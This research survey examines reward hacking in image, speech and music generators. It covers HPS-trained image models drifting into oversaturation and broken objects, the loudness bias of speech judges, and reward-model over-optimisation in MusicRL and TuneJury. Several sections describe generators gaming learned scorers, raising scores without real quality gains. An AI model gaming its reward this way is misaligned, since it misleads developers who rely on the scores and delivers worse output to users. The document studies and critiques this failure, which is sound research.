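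Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A judge model compares every pair of pictures in a group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. The generator trained this way kept the original look of FLUX.1-dev and did not collapse during the experiment. The prompt-following column in the table shows the percentage of requirements met in a test marked by the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

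| Reward | Prompt following | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.3 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 | 58.8 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS v2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

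None of the scorers in the last three columns was used in the training, and all of them gave the HPS v2 generator higher scores than the original. Only prompt following got worse. A developer who relied on these scorers would have missed the oversaturation. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the collapse with example pictures rather than viewers' ratings or measurements of saturation, so its size is uncertain.

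The Pref-GRPO paper's explanation is weaker than its result. The paper argues that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores, but the method then normalises the win rates too, which removes the extra spread. If the judge ranks four pictures consistently, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalising them gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same advantages as in the harbour example.

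Win rates limit the benefit of an extreme score. With rewards of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.330, the last picture's advantage is 1.73 when calculated from the rewards, but 1.34 when calculated from win rates, where it wins every comparison. This weakens the incentive to make one extremely vivid picture. A similar effect may explain why turning UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates removed much of the dark drift, even though the reward model stayed the same.

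The pairwise method also tolerated random errors. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10 per cent of the judge's decisions at random, the prompt-following score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. But a judge that consistently picks the more colourful picture would still teach the generator to add colour, so pairwise rewards may only delay the failure. The comparisons also increased the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

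### Vivid colour under HPS, broken objects under every reward

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. One run used HPS as the reward, another used an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present, and a third used a language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt. A fourth combined HPS with the detector. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the measurements for the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

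The HPS generator's pictures became over-saturated and their objects less accurate, even though its HPS and aesthetic scores rose. Adding the detector did not fix the over-saturation. Using either the detector or the language model alone led to plainer scenes centred on the requested object, and to lower aesthetic scores. All four runs used the same prompts, so the difference in colour most likely came from the rewards.

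Structural faults appeared under every reward, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether scorers rate faulty pictures lower, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean and a faulty picture for the same prompt. A pair counted as one point if the scorer rated the clean picture higher and half a point if it rated them equally, so random scoring would give an accuracy of about 0.50.

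| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Language model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, the result for HPS is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor did worse than guessing, and chance does not easily explain the difference (p is about 0.02). Perhaps the faulty pictures were more attractive in other respects. The detector and the language model mostly gave both pictures in a pair the same score, so optimising a generator against those scores does not steer it away from the fault.

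ArtifactReward, the last row, is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. Its reward is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question to correct the model's mistakes on about 200 curated pictures. The final version covers irregular lighting, misplaced objects and bad blending, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. The scorer could be less accurate on less familiar kinds of pictures.

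Hong and colleagues then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the results for the small and large versions of Janus-Pro, which have about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The second number in each pair is the rating with ArtifactReward.

| Reward | Realism, small | Realism, large | Aesthetics, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
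| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Language model | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. It lowered the aesthetic rating noticeably only for the HPS run, and Hong and colleagues attribute that drop to less exaggerated colour. GPT-4o evidently rated images higher for some of that colour, but this does not show whether people would do the same.

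The ratings also suggest that the other rewards may not have caused the broken objects. For the small generator, all three rewards improved realism even without ArtifactReward. The original generator probably already made warped rackets and extra limbs, and training on the rewards didn't remove them. The large generator gives better evidence of harm, since training on HPS or the detector made its images less realistic than before.

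### Why the best possible score differs between prompts

Ba and colleagues, in their paper on Pareto-guided optimal transport, propose that one cause of reward hacking is that training uses the same target for every prompt, although the highest score a good picture can reach differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a scorer gives more colourful pictures higher scores, and the best acceptable picture of a tropical sunset scores 0.32, while the best one of a foggy harbour scores 0.28. If training pushes both towards 0.32, the harbour picture can reach that score only if the generator colours the fog.

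The paper states this as a theorem about a training loss of the form C − R, where R is the reward and C is a constant target. But C has no effect on the training, because its gradient is zero. Minimising C − R is the same as maximising R, whether C is 0.32 or 100. The trouble arises because nothing stops the training when a picture reaches the best acceptable score for its prompt. The theorem also assumes that scores above this point come with lower quality, which is most of what it is meant to explain.

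The other proposed cause is weak scorers. On two collections of human choices, CLIP predicted the preferred picture 60 per cent of the time and HPS 73 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for two newer scorers called ICT and HP. Ba and colleagues built ICT, HP and one of the two collections themselves, so the comparison may favour their scorers. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on each scorer and described how the pictures eventually broke down:

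| Scorer | Typical breakdown |
|---|---|
| CLIP | Pixelated textures, lost detail, blur |
| HPS | Severe oversaturation, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes |
| HP | Faults along edges, oversaturated colour transitions |
| ICT | Overly smooth transitions, little depth (the mildest) |

Each scorer led to much the same breakdown under different training methods. The main method passed the score's gradient directly to the generator, without GRPO's group normalisation, and HPS still led to oversaturation. So the illusory advantage that group normalisation can create isn't necessary for this failure, though it may speed it up. The HPS result also shows that a scorer can predict people's choices well and still cause oversaturation.

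The method gives every prompt its own targets. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures per prompt, and the program keeps the scores of those that no other picture matches or beats on every scorer, which form the Pareto frontier. Optimal transport, a method for moving one set of points onto another with the least total movement, then assigns each new picture's scores to targets on the frontier. The generator can reach these targets because they come from pictures it has already made.

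GPT-4o also inspects sample pictures every 100 steps. If it detects a breakdown, the program drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. In the reported run, the program dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, and continued with ICT and HP. In this later stage, the targets come from newly generated pictures.

Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's pictures to the original generator's 76 per cent of the time, to the HPS-trained generator's 74 per cent of the time and to the HP-trained generator's 61 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures imply that people would choose the HPS-trained generator over the original only about 53 per cent of the time, and the HP-trained one about 67 per cent. On a different set of prompts, HPS scores were higher for the HPS-trained generator than for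 the original 88 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that HPS training increases the score far more than it increases how much people like the pictures, especially as the researchers chose the best version of each generator for the comparison.

The evidence that HPS scores rise while pictures get worse is less clear. For one prompt, human experts judged that HPS-induced reward hacking began at step 200, but the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500. This looks more like a collapse in training than a generator exploiting its reward.

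### How guidance oversaturates pictures

Classifier-free guidance needs no reward model. At each step, the generator makes one prediction of the finished picture with the prompt and another without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A guidance scale of w = 1 leaves the model's prompt-conditioned prediction unchanged. Developers use higher values because these usually make the picture match the prompt better, but higher values also produce oversaturated colours.

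*Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) explains why. For a picture of two pixels, with values measured as distances from mid-grey, the generator might predict 4 and 2 with the prompt, and 2 and 2 without it. At w = 5, guidance raises the first pixel from 4 to 12 and leaves the second at 2.

This addition has two parts. The first, 6.4 and 3.2, is parallel to the original prediction because it has the same 2:1 ratio. On its own, it would turn 4 and 2 into 10.4 and 5.2, multiplying both by 2.6. A strong contrast adjustment does the same thing, and in a colour picture it also raises saturation. The second part, 1.6 and −3.2, changes the pattern of the picture. In Sadat and colleagues' examples, the first part mainly added saturation, while the second improved quality.

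Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), reduces the parallel part and limits the size of each change. With Stable Diffusion XL at a guidance scale of 15, it lowered average saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 and contrast from 0.24 to 0.17. Both measures also fell in the other four generators tested. Since only the form of guidance changed, these experiments show that guidance can cause oversaturation.

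*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) confirms the effect for a related method, which exaggerates the difference between a strong generator and a weak one. The parallel part made up 50 to 60 per cent of the size of the added term, and pictures became oversaturated at scales above about 2. In *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, Song and Lai (2025) attribute oversaturation instead to a build-up of redundant low-frequency information, meaning broad areas of colour and brightness. The two explanations are compatible, because multiplying a whole picture mostly strengthens its broad areas, which usually contain most of its variation.

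Images with this side effect can score higher. In *Guidance Matters* (2026), raising the guidance scale from 5.5 to 20 for the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse" increased the HPS v2 score (multiplied by 100) from 31.5 to 32.6, even though the picture had begun to degrade. ImageReward scores also tended to rise with guidance, but scores from PickScore and the aesthetic predictor did not rise steadily.

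A better match with the prompt could explain part of that increase, but the paper's results for APG make it less likely to be the whole explanation. Across three sets of prompts, HPS v2 scored APG's pictures higher than those made with ordinary guidance only 18 to 22 per cent of the time. CLIP, which measures the match with the prompt, scored APG's pictures higher 47 to 50 per cent of the time, and the aesthetic predictor's results were also close to even. Something other than a poor match therefore lowered APG's HPS v2 scores, and its lower saturation and contrast are the obvious candidates.

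Guidance and reward training are thus hard to separate in practice. A developer who uses HPS v2 to choose a guidance scale will tend to set it too high, and a generator trained on HPS v2 may learn to imitate high guidance. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, use preference training as a form of guidance. They take the difference between the tuned and original generators' predictions, multiply it by an adjustable weight and add the result to the original prediction.

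### Which experiments isolate the scorer

To show that a scorer caused the saturation, an experiment has to change the reward and keep the generator, prompts and guidance the same.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reward | FLUX.1-dev, prompts, starting noise, guidance of 3.5 |
| Ba and colleagues | Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, training settings, guidance off |
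| Hong and colleagues | Reward | Janus-Pro, training prompts |
| *Guidance Matters* | Guidance | Generator and scorers, with no reward training |

Ba and colleagues' experiment controls for guidance best, because they set the guidance weight to zero and optimising for HPS still produced severe oversaturation. Wang and colleagues used guidance at the same strength for every reward, and only the HPS v2 runs became oversaturated.

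The base model can't explain these differences either, because each group used the same one for all the rewards it compared. This also rules out curated photographs, which can affect the result only through the base model, since this kind of training uses only prompts and the scores of the generator's own pictures. The base model still affects how bad the pictures get. In the inpainting experiments, using HPS v2 to choose pictures improved a plain generator but made a vivid one worse.

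This evidence does not show why a given commercial generator makes garish pictures. Its developers may have filtered the training photographs with an aesthetic predictor, used high guidance and trained on a preference reward, and each could have added some colour.

The evidence that the scorer is responsible is also weaker for contrast than for colour. Pan and colleagues compared generators before and after reward training. At each step, these generators predict a velocity, which sets how far and in what direction to move from noise towards a picture. After training on PickScore, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's velocities were 5 to 15 per cent larger under all three training methods tested. Increasing every velocity by 10 per cent raises the energy of the result by roughly 20 per cent, which appears as stronger variation in the picture.

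In the two cases measured, the variance of brightness rose by 24 and 46 per cent. Contrast, taken as the square root of that variance, therefore rose by about 11 and 21 per cent. This is a moderate average increase, though single pictures may have changed much more. Colour variation also moved away from its original level. Shrinking the velocities back to normal during generation removes the artefacts seen with guidance, but it did not remove them for these trained generators, apparently because training had adapted the rest of the network to the larger velocities.

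Pan and colleagues then calculated whether larger velocities would raise the reward, and found an average effect close to zero across 6,400 pictures. They also penalised oversized velocities during training. In one PickScore run the penalty barely changed the score, from 0.869 to 0.866, but the vision-language model Qwen3.5 chose the penalised generator's pictures 64 per cent of the time and the unpenalised generator's 35 per cent.

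So at least some of the extra contrast did not raise the reward, and looks like a by-product of the training. The calculation covers only small changes in velocity, and some pictures did score higher with them, so it doesn't prove that contrast has no effect on scores. But a high-contrast picture from a reward-trained generator is weak evidence that the scorer favours contrast. For example, training the same generator on PickScore also left it with less colour than before.

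### Whether the pictures are oversharpened

Researchers often list oversharpening alongside oversaturation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Judging by eye, Ba and colleagues saw distorted sharpness under HPS, and Pan and colleagues saw over-sharpened edges after training on PickScore and HPS v2.

Pan and colleagues' measurement can't distinguish sharpening from a plain increase in contrast, because both raise the variance of brightness. In the earlier sharpening example, a row of three pixels at 60 and three at 150, a plain contrast adjustment of c = 1.11 raises the variance by about 24 per cent without creating halos. Sharpening with k = 0.47 raises it by the same amount, entirely through halos at the edge.

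Other papers report blur and lost detail instead. Ba and colleagues found both when generators were optimised against CLIP, and excessive smoothness when they were optimised against ICT. *PAST* (2026), a paper on faster image generation, lists loss of detail and uniform patterns among the results of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues mention blurred edges and degraded textures in some of their examples and over-sharpened edges in others. PickScore may not discourage blur, since it gave blurred faces higher scores than sharp ones in Xu's tests.

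A picture can be both too smooth and too sharp. Skin may look like plastic while a hard bright line runs along the jaw, and viewers will disagree about which fault they see. Measuring edge halos separately from fine surface texture, before and after training, would show which fault each scorer produces. Oversharpening is plausible under HPS, but there is currently no good reason to expect it from reward training in general.

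## Whether speech and music scorers reward loudness

AI models that rate speech quality give louder recordings higher scores, but only by about as much as people do. The evidence on music scorers is less direct, and volume may have little effect on the scores from one of them. Testing whether such rewards make a generator louder requires separate measurements of its output before and after training.

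### Six speech judges and a change of volume

Speech judges are language models that listen to one or two audio clips and return a score, a preference or a short written verdict. Developers can use them to compare speech generators or to provide rewards for training them. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six of these judges in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* by changing only the volume of the clips. Four text-to-speech systems each read 20 sentences. The researchers set all 80 recordings to −30 LUFS, then made copies 3 and 6 dB louder and quieter.

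Five of the judges can compare two clips. Each compared every altered copy with its reference in both orders, because some judges tend to favour the first clip or the second. The order shifted SpeechJudge-GRM's results by 10 to 15 percentage points, more than loudness did. The table gives each judge's average preference for the altered copy, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Judge | 6 dB quieter | 3 dB quieter | 3 dB louder | 6 dB louder |
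|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge-GRM | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| UniSRM | 0.469 | 0.481 | 0.512 | 0.575 |
| SQ-LLM | 0.472 | 0.484 | 0.506 | 0.591 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.431 | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0.566 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.384 | 0.481 | 0.528 | 0.616 |
| Average | 0.451 | 0.484 | 0.513 | 0.578 |

All five judges significantly favoured the copy that was 6 dB louder. At 3 dB, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, although people can typically hear a change of 1 dB or less. Only the two Gemini models significantly marked down the copy that was 6 dB quieter.

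Fifteen people also chose the clip with "better overall naturalness and speech quality". Their average preference for the 6 dB boost was 0.612, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.548 to 0.671, based on only 88 judgements of 12 pairs. Four of the five judges fall inside that interval and SpeechJudge-GRM falls just below it, so the judges shared the human preference for louder clips but did not exceed it. They did favour wordiness more than people did. When two sentences had the same meaning, the judges preferred the wordier one at a rate of 0.707, against 0.547 for the listeners.

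The reference recordings were quiet, and even the boosted copies, at −24 LUFS, were not loud. Huo and colleagues used −23 LUFS for a separate test of emotional speech, and Spotify plays music at −14 LUFS by default. Listeners may have chosen the boosted copies because the reference was a little hard to hear. The experiment is good evidence that people and judges like quiet speech better when it is somewhat louder, but it did not test whether they would prefer speech at −12 LUFS to speech at −18 LUFS.

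### Why single scores and written reasons hid the preference

Four of these five judges can also score one clip at a time, and the preference almost disappeared when they did. The 6 dB boost raised UniSRM's scores by a small but significant 0.09 points on a scale of 1 to 5. SQ-LLM's scores did not change. The two Gemini models scored the louder copies slightly lower, but not significantly.

Rounding explains part of this. Suppose a judge internally rates the reference 3.7 and the louder copy 3.9. If it can only answer in whole numbers, it gives both a 4, but it can still pick the louder one in a direct comparison. SQ-LLM probably behaved like this, because it favoured the louder clip at a rate of 0.591 in pairs. A judge scoring one clip also has no other clip to compare its volume with, and random variation in its scores can hide a small effect.

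The sixth judge, SpeechJudge-BTRM, is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model that gives each clip a score, and it may be the most relevant to training. Making a clip 6 dB quieter lowered its score by 0.54, which predicts that 63 per cent of listeners would prefer the reference. Making it 6 dB louder changed the score by −0.12, which was not significant. Training a generator on this scorer would therefore penalise quiet speech but not reward extra volume, at least between −30 and −24 LUFS.

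Wang and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons delayed or prevented the oversaturation that single scores caused in image generators. In audio, however, pairwise comparisons revealed a loudness bias that was mostly hidden in single scores. A developer who switches to a pairwise judge to avoid one kind of reward hacking could therefore introduce another.

A developer who read UniSRM's explanations would have found almost no sign that it preferred loud clips. When Huo and colleagues searched the explanations for words about volume, none contained "loud", "loudness" or "volume", and fewer than 1 per cent mentioned amplitude, level or decibels. All of them used general terms such as naturalness, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) or quality. The researchers suggest that training examples teach judges the vocabulary of a marking scheme without teaching them to name the sound that decided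 their judgement. The search for loudness words covered only UniSRM, and a word count can't show whether the model registered the volume internally.

### What 6 dB is worth to an optimiser

In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 0.612 corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.612/0.388), or about 0.46, and the judges' average of 0.578 corresponds to about 0.31. Both gaps are modest, but the generator can gain them without improving the speech itself.

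Suppose a speech generator makes two versions of a sentence, one with a slightly wrong stress. At equal volume, listeners would prefer the correct version 57 to 43, a gap of 0.28. If the faulty version is 6 dB louder and the scorer adds 0.31 for that, the faulty version scores higher. A bonus of 0.46 would outweigh even a fault that listeners mark down 60 to 40, a gap of 0.41. In reinforcement learning, the louder versions would then get a small advantage in group after group.

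A reward model that copied the human votes perfectly would therefore reward the extra volume about 50% more than the average judge does. This comparison is uncertain because the human sample is small, and its confidence interval corresponds to gaps from 0.19 to 0.71.

These bonuses can't be scaled up to predict the effect of larger boosts, because the judges' response is not linear even over the range tested. If the bonus grew in proportion to the boost, 0.31 points at 6 dB would imply about 0.16 at 3 dB, but the judges' average of 0.513 implies only 0.05. The same assumption would give a bonus of 0.93 at 18 dB, with the louder clip winning 72 per cent of the time, but the response could rise, flatten or reverse above the tested range.

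Speech at −12 LUFS with peaks 15 dB above its average level would need to peak at +3 dBFS, which is above the ceiling of a 16-bit audio file. Once the peaks reach that ceiling, a reward for loudness also rewards compression or clipping, unless the scorer penalises the resulting sound.

### How MusicRL learned from users' choices

Rewards for music generators often start from much less controlled comparisons. For *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) collected votes from the public through a website running Google's music generator, MusicLM. Each prompt produced two 20-second clips, and the user could award a trophy to one of them. The researchers gave no instructions about what to listen for, because they wanted to capture each user's overall taste. They kept only votes from users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

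They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on 285,000 of these pairs. On the remaining 15,000, it predicted the user's choice 60 per cent of the time. When members of the research team judged 156 pairs themselves, they also agreed with the users 60 per cent of the time. Personal taste evidently accounts for much of the voting, so higher accuracy would be hard to reach.

Reinforcement learning on this reward raised the generator's average score from −1.5 to more than 1.5. If the new music leads by three points, users should choose it 95 per cent of the time. Human raters chose it 74 per cent of the time, excluding ties, which corresponds to a lead of about one point. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the raters were people with more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles, rather than the website's users. They also heard a version from 2,000 steps into training,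 which may have scored below the maximum. Still, this difference would be expected if the score had risen faster than people's liking for the music. Cideron and colleagues report that over-optimisation began within about 2,000 steps, and that pushing this reward too far could drastically weaken the match between music and prompt.

The loudness of the clips was not reported, so it isn't known whether the louder one tended to win. Other tests of the reward model are consistent with such an effect. Removing the prompt hardly changed the model's accuracy, so users were mostly not voting on how well the music fitted their request. A separate predictor of sound quality picked the winner only 53 per cent of the time. When the reward model was given only three to five seconds of each clip, its accuracy fell from 60 to 56 per cent, so more than half of its advantage over guessing came from something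 audible within a few seconds. That could be loudness, but it could also be the instruments, the genre or background hiss.

### What arena votes can reveal

Both MusicRL clips came from the same generator, so neither had a built-in advantage in volume. One clip can have that advantage when the two come from different generators, as they do on the website described in *Music Arena* (2025). Users there type a request, hear pieces from two systems, and vote for one, declare a tie or mark both as bad.

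Such votes show which system people prefer but not why, because each pair gets only one overall verdict. Suppose a commercial system writes better melodies than an older research model and also finishes its tracks 5 dB louder. The louder track will then win most battles, even if no voter cares about volume. A reward model trained on those votes could still learn to reward loudness, just as an image scorer can learn to reward colour from votes for a generator that draws well and also uses vivid colour. To separate the effect of loudness from that of quality, one could measure the loudness of the released clips and test whether a system wins more often against the same opponent when its clip is louder relative to the opponent's.

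Another site, the Artificial Analysis Music Arena, adjusts tracks towards −16 LUFS before people vote and caps their peaks at −1 dB, according to the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026). This removes most differences in level, but perhaps not all. If the site enforces the cap by limiting the volume of the whole track, a track whose peaks are 20 dB above its average loudness would play at −21 LUFS, 5 dB below the target, while a more compressed track could reach the target.

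Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, compared music scorers using 1,340 clear-cut votes from the first of these sites, Music Arena. They also trained their own scorer, which rates musicality separately from the match with the prompt. Its musicality score alone predicted the winner 73 per cent of the time, and adding the other score brought no improvement. This does little to explain the votes, because the scorer learned "musicality" from people's overall impressions. If those impressions include a liking for loud sound, the musicality score may include it too.

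Audiobox Aesthetics, a widely used scorer from Meta, did somewhat worse. Its four ratings, for production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness, picked the arena winner between 59 and 68 per cent of the time. The production-quality rating may favour loud, polished tracks, but the benchmark can't test this because it compares different pieces of music. The direct test, already used on the speech judges, is to score copies of one piece at several volumes, and then at several amounts of compression with the volume held constant.

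The benchmark's own annotators had more guidance than arena users. Ma and colleagues had 31 people judge musicality and the match with the prompt separately for 4,027 further pairs. The guidelines told them to consider production clarity, and listed distortion and clipping as faults. This should discourage a scorer from rewarding tracks loud enough to distort, though it could still score moderately louder tracks higher.

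The resulting scorer tends to rate classical, jazz and pop above electronic and experimental music. Classical and jazz recordings are usually less compressed than electronic ones, so a simple preference for compressed sound is unlikely to dominate its scores. But genres differ in many other ways, and pop is often heavily compressed too.

### What TuneJury rewards, and what training on it did

In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a music reward model from about 17,500 pairs of clips, including some from Music Arena. Paid crowdworkers supplied most of the judgements, and professional musicians rated one of the four collections of pairs. Two existing audio models convert each clip into a list of numbers, and a small network turns that list into a score. On pairs not used in training, the model gave the preferred clip the higher score 71 per cent of the time.

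Two of its checks bear on loudness. In the first, the researchers scored white noise at four levels from −60 to 0 dBFS.

| Level of white noise | Score |
|---|---|
| −60 dBFS | −3.90 |
| −40 dBFS | −4.03 |
| −20 dBFS | −3.97 |
| 0 dBFS | −4.59 |

Increasing the noise's amplitude a thousandfold didn't raise its score, and the loudest version scored lowest. The two audio models may largely discard overall volume. But noise is so unlike music that the result may not hold for music, which the check did not test at different volumes.

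In the second check, the researchers cut the tops off the waves in eight music clips and rescaled the result. With the cut at half the original peak, the average score fell from −0.10 to −0.31. With the cut at a tenth of the peak, it fell to −1.48. If the rescaling restored the original peaks, the first edit is the same as turning the music up by 6 dB and letting it clip. So TuneJury's penalty for distortion appears to outweigh any reward for added loudness. A good limiter distorts far less than this crude clipping, so the check provides little evidence of how the model would score a skilfully compressed track.

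Kim and colleagues then used a generator called FluxAudio-S to make 900 clips, scored them with TuneJury, and trained the generator on the top 90. They tried three learning rates, which control how strongly each update changes the generator, and repeated the process at the lowest rate for two more rounds. The last column of the table shows how much the generated clips, as a group, differ from 706 reference tracks, with lower values meaning a closer match.

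| Training | TuneJury score | Distance from reference music |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.26 | 1.76 |
| Gentle, one round | −0.10 | 2.05 |
| Medium, one round | 0.11 | 2.04 |
| Strong, one round | 0.15 | 2.43 |
| Gentle, two rounds | −0.22 | 2.59 |
| Gentle, three rounds | −0.43 | 2.74 |

After one round of training, the score was higher at every setting and the music was further from the reference tracks. The researchers call this pattern reward exploitation. They may be right, but no listeners compared the music before and after training, and music can move away from the 706 reference tracks without getting worse. The repeated rounds also don't fit the label, because their scores fell as the distance grew. That looks more like a generator deteriorating from training on its own output.

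A related experiment left the generators unchanged and adjusted only the random noise they started from, again to raise the TuneJury score. The distance from the reference music rose from 1.07 to 1.57 for Stable Audio Open Small, but fell from 4.26 to 2.05 for TangoFlux. TangoFlux had started with a very low score, so it probably had plenty of room for real improvement before any exploitation of the scorer could begin.

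The distance combines many properties of the music, such as instruments, rhythm and recording quality. A louder or more compressed output could contribute to it, but so could a shift from guitars to pianos.

### Whether any generator has become louder

None of these training runs shows a generator becoming louder or more compressed because of its reward. The MusicRL experiments tracked reward, sound quality, match with the prompt and raters' opinions, while the TuneJury experiments tracked reward, distance from reference music and match with the prompt. Neither reported the output's LUFS value or crest factor before and after training. Huo and colleagues warn that a biased judge could favour systems that merely raise the volume, but this is a prediction, since they trained no generator.

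There have been few preference-learning runs in audio to examine. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, screened about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Many of the older ones were about recognising emotions, not generating sound. The 6 per cent share depends heavily on the search terms, and the search dates from March 2025, before the TuneJury and speech-judge experiments. Even so, 30 papers in 15 years is a small number, and audio researchers have had far fewer chances to notice an overloud clip than image researchers have had to notice an oversaturated picture.

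An overloud clip is also easier to miss than a garish picture, which looks garish on any screen. A listener can turn down a loud clip without thinking about it, and many players lower the volume automatically.

If a reward favoured loudness, its effect would depend on how each clip was processed before scoring. If the raw output were scored, the generator could raise its score by increasing the volume. Some audio software scales every clip to the same peak level, which cancels any change in volume. The generator could then sound louder only by bringing the average level closer to the peaks, as a limiter does. The reward would therefore push it towards dynamic range compression, even if the scorer didn't favour compression itself.

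## Whether trained judges disagree, and when a popular taste is an error

Expert taste alone can't show that the public is wrong to choose the vivid picture or the louder clip, because trained judges don't simply dislike what untrained judges like. In the most direct comparison on colour, untrained viewers slightly preferred more saturated paintings, while viewers with some art training were indifferent. Trained and untrained listeners mostly rank loudspeakers and headphones in the same order. Professional designers who compare generated images often disagree with one another.

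### Saturated paintings and two groups of students

Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, compared 72 psychology students with 75 students of art history or design. They took 16 impressionist and expressionist paintings with muted colours and made a second version of each, with 50 to 80 per cent more saturation. They wanted the change to be noticeable to anyone but not garish.

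Each participant rated eight of the paintings in both versions. The pictures appeared one at a time, first for a tenth of a second and later for as long as the participant wished. In the second round, participants also rated their reactions on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Psychology students, original | Psychology students, more saturated | Art students, original | Art students, more saturated |
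|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking (0–100) | 46.5 | 49.4 | 49.8 | 49.2 |
| Interest | 2.55 | 2.74 | 2.85 | 2.84 |
| Boredom | 2.33 | 2.13 | 2.19 | 2.14 |
| Surprise | 1.90 | 2.22 | 2.14 | 2.41 |
| Confusion | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.80 | 2.05 |

The psychology students' liking rose significantly, by 2.9 points (p < 0.001), while the art students' did not change significantly (p = 0.41). The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.002). But the rise was only about a fifth of the standard deviation between participants (about 15 points), and Reymond and colleagues conclude that saturation has no major influence on liking.

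The art students found the saturated versions more confusing, perhaps because the colours did not match what they expected of the style. They evidently noticed that something was odd, but they did not like the pictures any less.

The art students were less expert than the study's label "experts" suggests. In one minute they could name 6.5 painters on average, compared with 4.5 for the psychology students. They were much more interested in art, but a curator or picture editor might have reacted more strongly. The choice of muted paintings also favoured the saturated versions. In the experiment by Kuijsters and colleagues, ratings had fallen when chroma was increased by 80 per cent, and viewers might also reject such a boost on a painting that was already vivid.

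### Retouched photographs, prints and loudspeakers

Professional retouchers seem to aim for much the same result that untrained viewers want. In *Color Enhancement of Digital Images by Experts and Preference Judgments by Observers* (Boust, Brettel and colleagues, 2006), image experts improved photographs to their own taste, and naive observers then said which versions they preferred. The experts divided each picture into large areas and moved the colours of familiar things towards their memory colours, the colours people remember them having. The observers, too, looked mainly at natural colours such as sky, skin and grass, and they accepted pictures that contained memory colours and looked coherent as a whole.

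Trained retouchers have the advantage of working area by area. They can deepen the colour of the sky in a harbour scene and leave the fisherman's face alone, whereas a saturation slider changes both.

Trained and untrained judges differ more when a picture contains technical faults. Cui (2003), in *Do experts and naive observers judge printing quality differently?*, found that the two groups agreed well on colour images where printer artefacts were least obvious. On a monochrome print, they ranked many of the samples in opposite order, and the experts tended to give more weight to the artefacts. Trained judges might likewise penalise edge halos or clipped colours that other viewers overlook, though Cui tested only prints.

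Audio researchers have long argued over whether to use trained listeners, whose tastes might differ from those of the people who buy the product. Olive (2008), in *Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?*, answers this objection with an 18-month experiment. Listeners rated four loudspeakers without knowing which was playing, while a machine moved each one into the same position. Trained and untrained listeners ranked the loudspeakers in essentially the same order, but the trained listeners gave lower ratings.

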